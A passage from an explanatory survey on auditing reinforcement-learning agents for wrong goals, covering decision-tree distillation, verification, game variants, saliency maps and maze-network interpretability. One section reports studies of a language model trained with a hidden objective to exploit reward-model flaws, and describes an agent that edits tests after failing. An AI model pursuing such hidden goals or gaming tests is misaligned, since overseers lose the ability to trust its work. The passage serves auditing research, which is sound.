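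Kohler and colleagues' timing experiments are consistent with this. They generated 500 random questions of this form for each environment and gave them to a neural-network solver. Verification time rose exponentially with network complexity, even though the largest networks they distilled were only 16 by 16. They reported times only for questions where the solver proved that no counterexample exists. They did not time trees, because trees need different software, so the times would not be comparable. For the same reason, they object to Bastani and colleagues' claim that trees are more interpretable than networks because solvers verify them faster.

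Bastani and colleagues used VIPER to produce three decision trees and proved a property of each. The tree for a simplified version of Pong never loses. The tree for balancing a pole on a cart is stable, meaning roughly that it brings the pole back towards upright after a small disturbance. The tree for Atari Pong has a form of robustness, meaning that small enough changes to the inputs leave its action unchanged.

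Robustness and stability have little to do with which goal an agent pursues. A Pong player that follows its opponent's paddle can still be robust, because moving that paddle slightly won't change the player's action. A proof that a player never loses is more relevant to the agent's goal, but it depends on the game rules that researchers give the solver. The solver might prove that a paddle-follower never loses if those rules make the opponent follow the ball, as the real game's code does, but it will return a counterexample if they allow the opponent to stop.

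Many properties concern what happens over a whole run, and in tasks with an element of chance they can only hold with some probability. Given a model of the environment, a model checker such as the one in the taxi study can compute that probability. A requirement that a robot reach its goal without a collision on the way, with a probability of at least 99%, looks like this:

P≥0.99 (¬collision U goal)

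The symbol ¬ means "not", and U means "until".

Gross describes a case where this check caught an error that a fidelity score would have hidden. A language model was writing a policy that had to keep a reserve of fuel. The system showed the model where its network differed from a set of optimal actions, and the model's corrections raised the agreement to 98.4% but broke the fuel requirement. The checker detected the violation, and one round of feedback fixed it. The checker ran the network itself, not a surrogate, in every reachable state. In environments small enough for this, an auditor can prove properties of the original agent and needs the tree only to read the policy.

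### What the drone study proved

Checking the drone networks directly was not practical, so Farooq and Iqbal verified the trees. They wrote 18 properties, and the trees for the five-drone team met 16 of them, including all five on safety. For example, the probability of a collision during a run was 0.3%, against a limit of 1%. The team captured all three targets within 200 steps only 43.8% of the time, below the required 50%, and it also fell short on dividing up roles. The check took 52 minutes for five drones and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven, on an ordinary desktop processor.

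To carry the safety result over from trees to networks, Farooq and Iqbal prove a bound. If the tree and the network disagree in a share ε of decisions and a run lasts H steps, then

p_network ≤ p_tree + H · ε.

In the worst case, every disagreement causes a crash. With a disagreement rate ε of 2.1% and 200 steps, the bound on the crash probability is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. Since no probability can exceed 1, the bound is uninformative, as they acknowledge. Guaranteeing the 1% limit would require an ε of at most 0.0035%, or about one disagreement in 29,000 decisions.

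They therefore ran the networks in 10,000 simulated episodes and found a collision rate of 0.2%, close to the trees' 0.3%. Only 7% of the disagreements happened when another drone was nearby, which helps explain why the collision rates are so close. The rates of capturing all the targets differed more, at 48.2% for the networks and 43.8% for the trees. But an auditor who trusts the simulations already has a collision rate for the networks, and so learns little more from the proof.

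The figures for the trees are estimates too. The checker handled the drones in pairs and used statistics from earlier runs to represent the rest of the team. Farooq and Iqbal say that, for seven drones, errors in those statistics could add at most 1.68 percentage points to the collision rate and would still leave it well below 1%. That can't be right, because adding 1.68 points would put any rate above 1%. The rate probably does stay under the 1% limit, but the evidence for that is the simulation, where the seven-drone team's rate was 0.38%.

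All of these results assume that the drones start at random positions spread evenly over the grid, as in training. Farooq and Iqbal warn that the safety figures could differ if the drones started in a cluster or near the edge. They can rerun the check for other starting positions without distilling new trees, but someone has to think of the positions to test.

### Choosing what to prove

A solver can check only the questions people give it. Farooq and Iqbal thought of 18, all about things a drone designer would naturally worry about. Kohler and colleagues say that designing questions to cover every risk is an open problem, and they used random ones because they only wanted to measure speed. Someone would have to suspect that the CoinRun agent is running to the right before thinking to check for it with a solver.

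An auditor can avoid guessing the proxy goal by stating the intended goal as the property to prove. For CoinRun, the auditor would ask the solver to prove that the agent always reaches the coin. An agent that runs to the right would fail, and the auditor wouldn't need to know why. But the solver needs a model of the game, and if the model always puts the coin at the right-hand end, as the training levels did, the agent will pass. The auditor has to think of letting the coin move, as they would for an ordinary test. Gross's experiments show how much the model matters. All six policies written for a transport task with two jobs achieved the best possible result on that task, but only four were certain to complete three jobs.

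A more mechanical approach is to ask about every feature in turn. For feature j, the solver looks for two states, s and s′, that differ only in that feature and lead to different actions:

find s, s′ with s_k = s′_k for all k ≠ j, and π(s) ≠ π(s′).

For a Pong policy with 20 features, this takes 20 questions, and the auditor doesn't need a hypothesis about any of the features. The answers would show that the INTERPRETER program responds to the opponent's paddle. For a policy that ignores the coin, the solver would prove that the coin's position never changes the action. With a small tree, a person can get nearly the same information by listing the features it tests, so the method would be most useful for trees with thousands of nodes.

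The auditor still has to judge which dependencies are wrong. The drone trees use 32 to 38 of their 50 features, and most of those dependencies are probably legitimate. The solver queries also cover only features in the state description. If the description for Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents had recorded only "yellow", it would have left out the red and green channels, and the solver could not have checked whether the agents depended on them.

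## Agents that see images and agents built on language models

In the Atari audits, software read each object's position from the game's memory and gave the policy an almost perfect list. A robot with a camera has no such memory to read, and an agent built on a language model takes in and produces text. Before fitting a tree to either one, auditors have to decide what the tree may test and find a way to measure it.

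### What an object extractor adds

Most of the Atari studies used an object extractor called OCAtari, which can build its list of objects from the game's memory or from the screen. According to *OCAtari* (2023), reading memory is about 50 times faster on average. Delfosse and colleagues chose the memory method for SCoBots to save computing time.

Even a perfect extractor lists only what its designers chose to include. AtariARI, an older set of labels for the same games' memory, omits the shields in Space Invaders and both the divers and the oxygen bar in Seaquest. A Seaquest tree built on those labels would never mention divers, even if the agent responded to them, so an auditor could learn nothing from their absence. The tree would also have no oxygen variable to account for why the submarine surfaces. It might instead use another quantity that changes as the oxygen runs out, which a reader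 could mistake for evidence of a wrong goal.

Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that their object lists leave out the maze in Ms. Pacman. A list of positions shows that a ghost is 20 pixels away, but not whether it is one step away or reachable only by a long detour. An agent that sensibly runs past a ghost on the other side of a wall would therefore look reckless. The list must also include the properties that matter in each game. Colour is irrelevant in Pong, but in Ms. Pacman it distinguishes the ghosts that the player can eat from the dangerous ones.

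*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) gives an idea of how much performance an agent can lose when it receives a list of objects instead of an image. In the maze-like game Amidar, an agent that saw the ordinary screen scored 565, one that saw the screen with everything except the objects masked out scored 491, and one that received the objects as a list of numbers scored 199. In Bowling, all three scored between about 62 and 67. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the drop in Amidar. The list did make the agent less sensitive to appearances. When the researchers redrew the player as a roller, the ordinary agent's score fell to 150, while the list-based agent scored 202, about the same as before.

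A real extractor also makes mistakes. To imitate them, Delfosse and colleagues hid objects 5% of the time and shifted positions randomly, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels along each axis. Agents trained on these noisy lists did about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. That is encouraging for training, but the agents were small neural networks, not trees, and the researchers measured only their scores. The test doesn't show whether someone reading a tree built on noisy lists would still notice the opponent's paddle in Pong.

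Noise could easily mislead that reader. In the earlier Pong example, the network follows the ball, but a tree that follows the opponent's paddle matched it in 99% of states. Suppose the auditor's extractor always finds the paddles but misses the small, fast ball in 5% of frames. A tree that follows the ball has to guess in those frames. If it guesses right half the time, it matches the network in only 97.5% of states. The fitting algorithm will then select the tree that follows the paddle, and the auditor will flag a sound agent because of a fault in the extractor.

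Conversely, the network may respond to something that the extractor filters out, such as the timer or the score display, and no tree built on the extractor's list can reveal that dependence.

### A readable agent that starts from pixels

Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, built the first SCoBot that learned to find objects itself. One network learned to reconstruct the screen from separate objects, producing a box and a numerical code for each. A clustering algorithm sorted the codes into classes such as "ball", and a tracker linked objects from one frame to the next. A second network learned to play from the relations between objects, and the ECLAIRE method then converted that network into if-then rules that vote on each action.

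The extractor worked well enough in Boxing and Pong, though in Pong it often failed to find the ball. In the skiing game, it correctly identified only about four objects in five and labelled many trees as the player. A rule that refers to the player's distance from a flag could therefore be using a tree's distance instead.

The next table gives average scores over five episodes for networks with two hidden layers and for the rules extracted from them. "True objects" come from the game's memory, and "learned objects" come from the extractor. The short list leaves out some relations between objects.

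| Game and list of relations | Network, true objects | Rules, true objects | Network, learned objects | Rules, learned objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, short list | 19.0 | 15.0 | 16.8 | 14.4 |
| Pong, full list | 17.4 | 4.8 | 16.8 | −7.6 |
| Boxing, short list | 78.8 | 67.2 | 39.8 | 37.8 |
| Boxing, full list | 93.0 | 91.2 | 65.0 | 51.8 |

For comparison, agents that learned directly from the screen scored 16.4 in Pong and 90.3 in Boxing. In Boxing, the extractor caused most of the loss in score. In Pong, it barely lowered the rules' score with the short list. With the full list, the network won comfortably but the rules extracted from it lost, so they did not accurately describe how the network played.

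This complicates an audit, because the list that gave the best readable Pong player may also leave out the relation an auditor is looking for, such as the distance to the opponent's paddle. The short-list player's success is also a little suspicious, since its extractor often missed the ball. The tracker may have supplied the missing positions, or the player may have been following the opponent. A run in NoEnemy, the variant with an invisible opponent, would help show which explanation is right.

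Missing objects can also make a rule misleading. When the extractor fails to find an object, the system sets the relations that involve it to zero. A rule that tests whether the distance to the ball is close to zero may therefore look like a rule for hitting the ball, when it actually fires because the ball has disappeared from the list. Grandien and colleagues conclude that building an agent in separate stages can let errors accumulate.

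### How the list of features grows

The number of possible relations grows much faster than the number of objects, as INTERPRETER's differences between features show. For p features, *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* counts p² differences in addition to the original p, so the total is

p + p² = p(p + 1).

In Seaquest, p is 172 and the formula gives 29,756. That count includes each difference in both directions, and each feature minus itself. Counting each difference once and leaving out each feature minus itself gives p(p + 1)/2, or 14,878.

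An extraction run collects 100,000 records. If each value takes eight bytes, a table with 14,878 columns takes up about 12 gigabytes before tree fitting starts. This helps explain why fitting ran out of memory in the largest games, which have up to 200 features. The developers counted those failures as random play. With the 54 features that remain after masking, the Seaquest table has 1,485 columns and takes up about 1.2 gigabytes.

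The table of features and their differences becomes much larger when the features come from camera images. A street scene with 100 objects and ten properties for each has 1,000 features. Adding one difference for each pair of features gives 500,500 columns, and 100,000 records would take up 400 gigabytes. Masking would also help less, because it removes only features that stay exactly constant. A paddle's horizontal position is constant in the game's memory, but an estimate from images with 3 pixels of noise would vary from frame to frame, so the mask would keep it.

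An auditor could reduce the number of differences by subtracting only quantities of the same kind. If half of Seaquest's 172 features were horizontal positions and half were vertical, the number would fall from 14,706 to 7,310. This would also remove the tests that subtract a horizontal position from a vertical one, which nobody can interpret. But each such restriction requires the auditor to decide, before reading the policy, which cues the agent might be using.

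### Readable policies from images in 2025 and 2026

*ReShap* has some of the strongest results, by score, for decision trees that work from Atari screens. A network reduces four successive frames to 16 numbers, and a tree uses those to choose an action. In Ms. Pacman, the trees almost exactly matched the returns of two agents trained with different algorithms. In RoadRunner, they earned 98.9% of one agent's return and 102.7% of the other's. But the trees reveal almost nothing about the agents' goals, because the 16 numbers have no known meaning.

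Concept-based policies are given named concepts during training. *LICORICE* (2024) trains a network whose choices must pass through a layer of these concepts. It is designed for cases where labeled images are limited, but someone still has to choose the concepts.

*Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents iTRACE, a method that uses models capable of processing both images and text to identify and measure the features that matter in an environment. It queries ChatGPT-4o 50 times about which features matter and uses the most common answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then writes code to measure those features in images that a separate tool has segmented. The researchers generated 50 versions of the code, discarded those that crashed or always returned the same values on 100 test images, and kept the most common of the rest.

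That code was about 20,000 times too slow for training, so a small network was trained on 7,000 images to imitate it. A tree then learned to act on the network's output. In a skiing game, a grid world and a driving simulation, the trees came close to the scores of networks trained on the images.

The network reproduced most of the yes-or-no features with more than 95% accuracy, but this was measured against the generated code, so an accurate network would also repeat any mistakes in the code, such as confusing the skier with a decoration. In the skiing game, some example labels did miss the skier or mark scenery as part of it, although the researchers found that the resulting code still worked well across frames. They did not test readability directly and relied on an earlier human study of similar trees.

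I expect the choice of features to be the bigger problem for auditing, though my only evidence is the prompts, which have the model list what an agent *should* need to decide well. For the skiing game, it named the next gate, the nearest tree, and the skier's position and speed. An auditor also wants the cues that a competent player shouldn't need, and a list made this way tends to leave them out. iTRACE also trains a new policy, so it cannot explain an existing network.

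*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) describes NEXUS, a system that shortens the readable part of the policy by having it choose between skills instead of single actions. In Seaquest, a few rules decide whether the submarine should surface, fight or rescue divers, and a separate neural network carries out each skill. For example, the submarine surfaces if its oxygen is low or it has collected all the divers. Each decision takes three checks on average. An earlier method whose rules choose single actions needed 16 rules and about 24 checks. NEXUS still relies on another program to extract the objects first.

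The NEXUS rules take a minute to read, but they show what the designers intended, since a language model drafted them from the game's manual and a person corrected them. What the agent learned is in its skills, which nobody can read. A skill called "rescue divers" is named after the reward used to train it, but it may have learned something else. The designers of the CoinRun agent could fairly have called it "collect the coin", although it hadn't learned to pursue the coin. An auditor would have to test each skill in environment variants, as with any other network.

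Emunds and colleagues ran a test of this general kind by removing all the enemies from Seaquest after training. The agents with readable rules rescued more divers than before, while the ordinary networks remained poor at it. This suggests that the rules steer the agent towards the intended goal, but the experiment didn't test whether a reader could detect a skill that had learned the wrong goal.

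### Why the recipe stalls for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that gives a language model a task and the results of earlier steps, then carries out the actions the model writes, such as running a command or sending an email. Every stage of distilling such an agent into a tree is difficult.

A language-model agent's observations and actions are open-ended text. *ReShap* suggests, as future work, treating the user's prompt as the observation and each token, a word or part of a word, as an action. A 500-token email would then be 500 decisions, each among tens of thousands of tokens, and a rule that explains why the model wrote "the" would not explain why it sent the email. The auditor needs larger units, such as "asks for permission" or "deletes a file", but there is no agreed list of these units or of the features a decision tree should test.

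The agent's behaviour also depends on its history. A policy without memory makes the same choice whenever it is in the same state, so an auditor can record all its choices on a 20-by-20 grid with 400 queries. If the agent remembers what happened, and each move can have two outcomes, 20 moves produce 2²⁰ possible histories, more than a million.

Even fidelity is harder to define for agents built on language models because, as Gross notes, two calls to a model with the same prompt can return different text. Suppose that in a given situation an agent asks for permission 70% of the time and goes ahead without it 30% of the time. Two runs would make the same choice only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A surrogate that always asks would match the agent in 70% of runs, so it would score higher on fidelity than a second copy of the agent. Yet it would never go ahead without permission, which is the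 behaviour an auditor most wants to see.

Finally, the auditor has no single intended goal to compare the policy with. Developers train language models in stages, first to predict text and later on human ratings and tasks with checkable answers. The intended goal in Pong is to win points, but developers need pages to describe what they want from an assistant, and parts of the description conflict, as they did for InstructGPT when a helpful answer was also harmful.

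### Cases where the recipe still works

Most of these obstacles disappear if the model has to choose from a short list of actions and sees only the current state. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-Making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) present a tool for this case. It describes a state in words, asks the model for an action, works out which states could follow, and repeats until it has covered every state the model can reach. A model checker then calculates the probability that the model meets a stated requirement. The researchers had to fix the model's random choices so that it always gave the same answer in the same state. The models they tested in small grid worlds generally did worse than agents trained by reinforcement learning.

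This verifies the language model itself, so an auditor doesn't have to trust a surrogate. It would also give the auditor a full table of states and actions, and fitting a readable tree to that table would be straightforward. But an agent that works for hours on a software project doesn't resemble this setting.

An auditor could try the more modest step of fitting a small tree to thousands of logs from such an agent. For a coding agent, the features might include whether the tests are failing, how many attempts the agent has made, and whether it can edit the test files. The actions might be "edit the program", "edit the tests" and "ask for help". The tree could show that the agent starts editing the tests after three failed attempts, which would be a useful warning. Because this is behaviour cloning, the tree would be unreliable in situations that the logs don't cover. The auditor would also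 find this fault only because somebody had thought to record whether the agent edited the tests.

Some agents use a language model to write their policy as code, which then chooses the actions. An auditor can read that code directly, without distillation or a fidelity test, if it is short and doesn't call a neural network. The NEXUS rules are a partial example. Their developers warn that code written this way can implement a proxy objective or set its conditions too strictly, and they had to adjust the model's output. The iTRACE researchers had ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write complete if-else policies for their three tasks, but considered language models unable to produce valid policies without further training. In Gross's later experiments, newer models wrote the weights of small networks that performed optimally.

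A coding agent is a different case because the programs it writes are its actions, and its policy is still the language model that decides which programs to write. Reading the programs shows an auditor what the agent did on those occasions, but doesn't reveal the policy behind them.

### What developers do before release

Without a readable policy, developers mostly examine the model's behaviour. They test it in many invented situations and look for signs of an unintended goal. Often a second language model simulates the user and a third grades the transcripts. Developers publish some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 describes a search for hidden goals, deceptive reasoning and attempts to undermine safeguards, among other things.

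Auditors also read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. If a model writes that it will change the tests because it can't fix the program, the auditor learns why it acts as well as what it does. Both methods have limits, because models may recognize that they are being tested and their written reasoning has become a less reliable indication of how they make decisions.

To test whether such audits work, researchers need a model whose goal they already know. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a planted-goal model, one deliberately given a particular goal. The model learned about supposed flaws in the systems that score language models' answers, and then learned to exploit them. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes that didn't call for any. Four teams who did not know the objective had three days to investigate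 the model.

Three of the four teams found it. Those three had access to the model's internal workings and training data, and they combined several techniques, including searches of the data and conversations designed to make the model reveal it. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find it. Outside auditors often have the same limited access, so the overall success rate probably overstates how often they would succeed.

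Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, gave a similar task to auditors that were language-model agents. A single agent identified the planted objective in 13% of its investigations. When another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations, the success rate rose to 42%, still less than half. The second figure is more relevant to a developer because automated audits are easy to repeat.

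## Other ways to find a wrong goal

Developers audit language models mostly by studying their behaviour, and the same approach works for agents trained in simulators, where the situation is much easier to control. Auditors can also look inside such agents, or predict their goals from how they were trained. Most of these methods end with running the agent in a changed environment, so they differ mainly in how the auditor decides what to change.

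### Changing the environment

The most direct method is to run the original agent, rather than a surrogate, in variants of its environment. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) provides a collection of variants for Atari games. The games' source code isn't public, so HackAtari edits a game's memory while the game runs. In Freeway, one block of memory cells holds the colours of the cars and another controls their movement, so writing the same value to a whole block gives all the cars the same colour or speed. The right cell can be hard to find. For example, Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two places, and the game overwrites any change to one of them at the next step.

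Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on the ordinary games for 10 million frames, then tested them in the variants. They also trained new agents in the variants, and had at least three people play both versions of each game. The table gives average scores for some of the games.

| Game and change | Agent trained on the ordinary game, playing it | Same agent in the variant | Agent trained in the variant, playing it | People, ordinary game | People, variant |
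|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stops after returning the ball | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway, cars all one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Freeway, cars all at one speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Ms. Pacman, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Boxing, player has one usable arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

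The agents trained in the variants serve as a control. They won easily in Pong, so the variant's difficulty can't explain the ordinary agent's collapse. The Freeway agent lost about a fifth of its score when the cars changed colour, which suggests that it had been using colour as a cue, although colour is irrelevant to crossing the road.

The Kangaroo result is much weaker evidence, though it looks the most dramatic. With the monkeys gone, the agent had nothing to punch and scored zero, as expected if its goal was to punch monkeys. But agents trained without monkeys also scored zero, so this kind of training may never find the way up to the joey. The variant therefore can't show whether the agent had the wrong goal or had never learned to climb.

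*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) later extended the collection to more than 200 variants of 33 games and covered more training algorithms, with agents trained for 200 million frames. It also compared agents with people on one variant of each of 15 games. People improved in 13 games, did slightly worse in Bank Heist and did noticeably worse in Ms. Pacman. All the agents that played from pixels did badly. The most robust, trained with the IMPALA algorithm, still lost more than half its score in ten of the 15 games.

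Agents that worked from lists of objects did better, and colour changes hardly affected them. The SCoBots decision trees lost less than 30% in nine of the 15 games. But most gameplay changes still hurt these agents, so a developer who releases a readable policy needs to test it in variants too.

These results don't show how common such faults are, because Blüml and colleagues picked variants on which most agents were already doing badly and people seemed likely to do well. The comparison is also a little unfair to the agents, because each person had 15 minutes in the variant and could adapt while playing, whereas the agents could not learn anything new. This hardly matters to an auditor, who needs the human scores only to show that the variant is no harder than the original.

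A bigger problem is that a lower score doesn't identify the agent's goal, or even show that it still has one. In their maze games, Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculated both the reward for the intended goal and the reward each agent would have earned if the proxy had been the goal. An agent that scores low on the first and high on the second is clearly still competent at earning the proxy reward. Auditors could do the same in Atari games whenever they have a particular proxy in mind.

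Variant tests also need a baseline, because a success rate alone can make a wrong goal look partly correct. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always on the right got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The researchers think the difference might come only from the first agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The great strength of this method is that the auditor tests the agent that the developer will release, rather than a surrogate that may behave differently. The weakness is that someone must guess which cue to change. Changing Seaquest's varying features one at a time would take 54 variants, and changing them in pairs would take another 1,431. Running them all would take little compute, because editing the memory barely slows the game down, but someone would have to build each variant and work out how a sound agent would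 behave in it.

### Saliency maps

An importance map, also called a saliency map, might tell an auditor what to change. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made their maps by blurring a small patch of the current frame and measuring how much the network's output changed:

S = ½ ‖π_u(I) − π_u(I′)‖²

I is the frame, I′ is the same frame with the patch blurred, and π_u is the list of numbers the network converts into action probabilities. A patch gets a high score S if blurring it changes those numbers a lot. The researchers repeated this every five pixels, which takes 256 blurs for an 80-by-80 frame.

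Their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. They thought from watching it play that it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top. They changed their minds when the maps showed that, while the ball was approaching, the agent's output depended mostly on its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. They concluded that it had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the game was so predictable, and had overfitted to this particular opponent.

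Later maps were more reassuring because they marked the ball and both paddles, but the Pong agents were in fact relying on the opponent's paddle. The two sets of maps don't necessarily conflict, because they come from different kinds of agent and the researchers suspected different faults. Greydanus and colleagues' agent had a memory that carried information from one frame to the next, and they blurred only the current frame. If the agent had already worked out where the ball was going, hiding the ball for one frame wouldn't change its output much. So a faint ball on the map fits both a memorized series of moves and an agent that had tracked the ball a moment earlier. They did not test their suspicion in a variant. They also never suggested that the agent was following the opponent's paddle, and the map shows no sign of it in the situation they describe.

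The PPO agents in the HackAtari experiments had no such memory. They saw only the last four frames and had to get their information from the screen, so it isn't surprising that maps of agents like these light up more objects. But a bright paddle only shows that blurring the paddle changes the agent's output. The opponent's paddle would light up for an agent that plays well by watching its opponent to aim past it, and also for an agent that has the fault and copies its opponent's height.

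Maps work much better when the wrong cue is in a part of the screen that shouldn't matter. Greydanus and colleagues tested this by training agents to predict an expert agent's moves, with a row of "hint pixels" added at the top of the screen. The hint pixels showed the expert's move for one group of agents and were random for a control group. All the agents played at least as well as the human baseline, and the researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The maps clearly distinguished the groups in all three games tested, because only the first group depended on the hint pixels.

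They then showed 31 students videos of a faulty agent and a control agent playing Breakout, and asked which had the more robust strategy. Without maps, 35.5% correctly chose the control. This rose to 58.1% when the same students watched the videos again with maps, but eight still preferred the faulty agent, which was reading the answers off the top of the screen, and another five couldn't tell. The students would probably have found Pong harder, because the wrong cue there is an object that any good player might watch. Towers and colleagues' participants, who had to infer goals in Ms. Pacman, did no better than chance with maps of this general kind.

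The dark areas of a saliency map can be as informative as the bright ones. Greydanus and colleagues noticed from these maps that their Ms. Pacman agents weren't tracking the ghosts, so they examined the game's reward. They found that an agent received zero reward, rather than a penalty, when a ghost caught it. They couldn't have learned this from the maps alone.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's internal numbers to work out how it computes its choices. The best-studied case of goal misgeneralization is a maze-solving agent that Langosco and colleagues trained. The agent is a mouse that has to find a piece of cheese, and in training the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right of the maze. When the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse often goes to the top-right corner anyway.

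*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines one of these networks. Each of its layers produces a stack of grids called channels, and every grid covers the whole maze. The researchers found several channels whose numbers rose wherever the cheese was, then changed those numbers by hand while the network was running. According to a forum post with the same title, changing a single number out of tens of thousands could draw the mouse to a chosen spot. This worked reliably when the spot was towards the upper right, and less well elsewhere. Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) report in a summary of the work that changing all the cheese channels controlled the mouse better than changing only one.

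This is stronger evidence than a saliency map or a distilled tree can give, because the researchers altered the original network and its behaviour changed as they expected. But an auditor who found channels in this network that track the cheese, and showed that the mouse responds to them, could easily have concluded that the mouse was after the cheese and approved it. In fact the mouse often walks away from the cheese. The researchers describe it as pursuing more than one goal, and the maze affects which one it follows. An auditor who finds the intended goal in a network therefore has to keep looking for others.

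*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* narrows the search by comparing the network's activity in two mazes that differ by one wall. To reach the cheese, the mouse has to go up in the first maze and right in the second. Any part of the network with the same activity in both mazes can't be responsible for the difference in direction, and this comparison singled out one channel for closer study.

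In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) used quicker methods to study a maze network and learned less. In the first layer, they saw activity at walls, paths and corners. A little deeper, they found no channel that responded only to the cheese, and suggested that the network might recognise the cheese in a later layer or might be ignoring it. Pictures of this activity are easy to misread. For one picture, they attribute the activity to the mouse in the text but to the cheese in the caption.

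The researchers learned more from a handful of mazes they designed themselves. With no cheese in the maze, the mouse still went up with a probability of over 80%. To test whether the corner was a stop on the way to the cheese, they put the mouse in the corner and the cheese off to the left. The probability that it would move left was under 10%, so that explanation looks wrong. But these are variant tests, which anyone could have run without examining the network's internals.

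None of the researchers seem to have published how many hours their work took. The first project had seven authors and two grants, and it studied one agent with 3.5 million parameters. The results appeared first as a forum series, then as a paper. *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* (TurnTrout, 2023) lists four posts in the series. The researchers also started with a great advantage because they already knew that this network misgeneralized, which is why they chose it.

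For CoinRun, there is less evidence from inside the network, and Langosco and colleagues' analysis of the critic suggested the wrong proxy goal. Researchers have begun to describe more complicated processes. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), for example, describes how a network plans its moves in the puzzle game Sokoban. Understanding how an agent plans would help an auditor, but it wouldn't establish what goal the agent is planning for.

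### Searching for bad levels

Another option is to have a program look for situations in which the agent fails. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used such a search for training. It relies on regret, which is the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward that the agent actually gets:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here θ is a level, V(π; θ) is the average reward that policy π earns in it, and the maximum is over all policies π′. In a maze with the cheese in the usual corner, a mouse that heads for the corner has a regret of zero. If the cheese is somewhere else, the same mouse might earn nothing where a better one would earn 1, so its regret would be 1. Low reward alone would be a worse guide, because the search would fill up with mazes where no mouse can reach the cheese, which have a regret of zero.

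In minimax-regret training, a program called the adversary searches for levels where the agent has high regret, and the agent learns to reduce that regret. The adversary repeatedly gives the agent levels that expose a fault, even if those levels are so rare that ordinary training could miss it.

In theory, this prevents goal misgeneralization. If the agent can see the whole level, an ideal policy has zero regret in every level. If training gets within ε of that ideal on the worst levels the adversary can pick, the agent's regret is at most ε in every level, so its average regret after release is also at most ε, whatever mix of levels it meets. The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen, and it assumes that the reward is correct in all of them.

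Real adversaries aren't perfect. A simple version samples levels from the ordinary training distribution and reuses the ones with the highest regret. A stronger version, called ACCEL, also makes small random edits to those levels. In the maze with cheese in the corner, standard training needed about 10% of levels to have the cheese elsewhere to learn the right goal, but all the regret-based methods learned it with 1%. When ACCEL also had a program that calculated the best possible score in each level, it was robust in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

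Without that program, the adversary has to estimate the best possible score, and the researchers used the highest score the agent had ever achieved in the level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than standard training in a game about collecting keys to open chests. An agent rarely gets a high score by luck in the levels that separate the two goals, so the estimates were too low and the adversary concentrated on the wrong levels.

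The method is a remedy, but a developer could also use it as a test by keeping the agent fixed while the adversary searches for the levels with the highest regret. A person would then look for what these levels have in common, such as cheese far from the corner, without having to guess the proxy goal beforehand.

However, the auditor would need to estimate the best possible score differently. A fixed agent that always ignores the cheese never scores much above zero in the levels the auditor wants to find. If the estimate were the agent's own highest score, its estimated regret there would also be close to zero, and the search would miss those levels. The auditor would instead need to get the estimate from a program that solves each level, which is easy for mazes, or from a second agent that can reach the cheese.

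Random sampling can find levels that separate the goals even when they are rare. If a share α of levels separates them, the chance that at least one of n random levels does so is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. For α of one in a thousand, about 3,000 levels give a 95% chance. For one in 100,000, about 300,000 are needed, which is still feasible in a fast simulator. But if the generator never moves the cheese, random sampling can't find such a level, and the search can succeed only if its edits can move the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that ACCEL could prevent the fault even with such a generator, as long as it could make that kind of edit. Somebody therefore still has to think of making the cheese movable, although they needn't suspect that its position matters.

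The auditor would also have to separate wrong goals from other causes of high regret. A mouse that gets lost in long corridors has high regret in mazes with long corridors, whatever its goal is. Once the auditor suspects a wrong goal, a systematic sweep can help confirm it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents on 122 levels with the same walls and starting point but with the cheese in different places, then coloured each square by the agent's score. Such a map shows how far from the corner the cheese has to be before the mouse stops going to it.

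### Predicting goals from training history

An auditor might be able to predict an agent's goal before testing it. Brown and Young attempted this with their maze agents, whose preferences among objects were fairly coherent. They used 298 agents, trained in one or two stages, sometimes with a second object in the maze as a distraction. They tested every agent in 276 environments, one for each pair of 24 objects, and ran 100 episodes in each, for a total of more than eight million episodes.

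For the 108 agents trained without distractions, a model with one score per object picked out the preferred object in 89.7% of held-out pairs. If an agent gives objects A and B the scores a and b, the model predicts that it will choose A over B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

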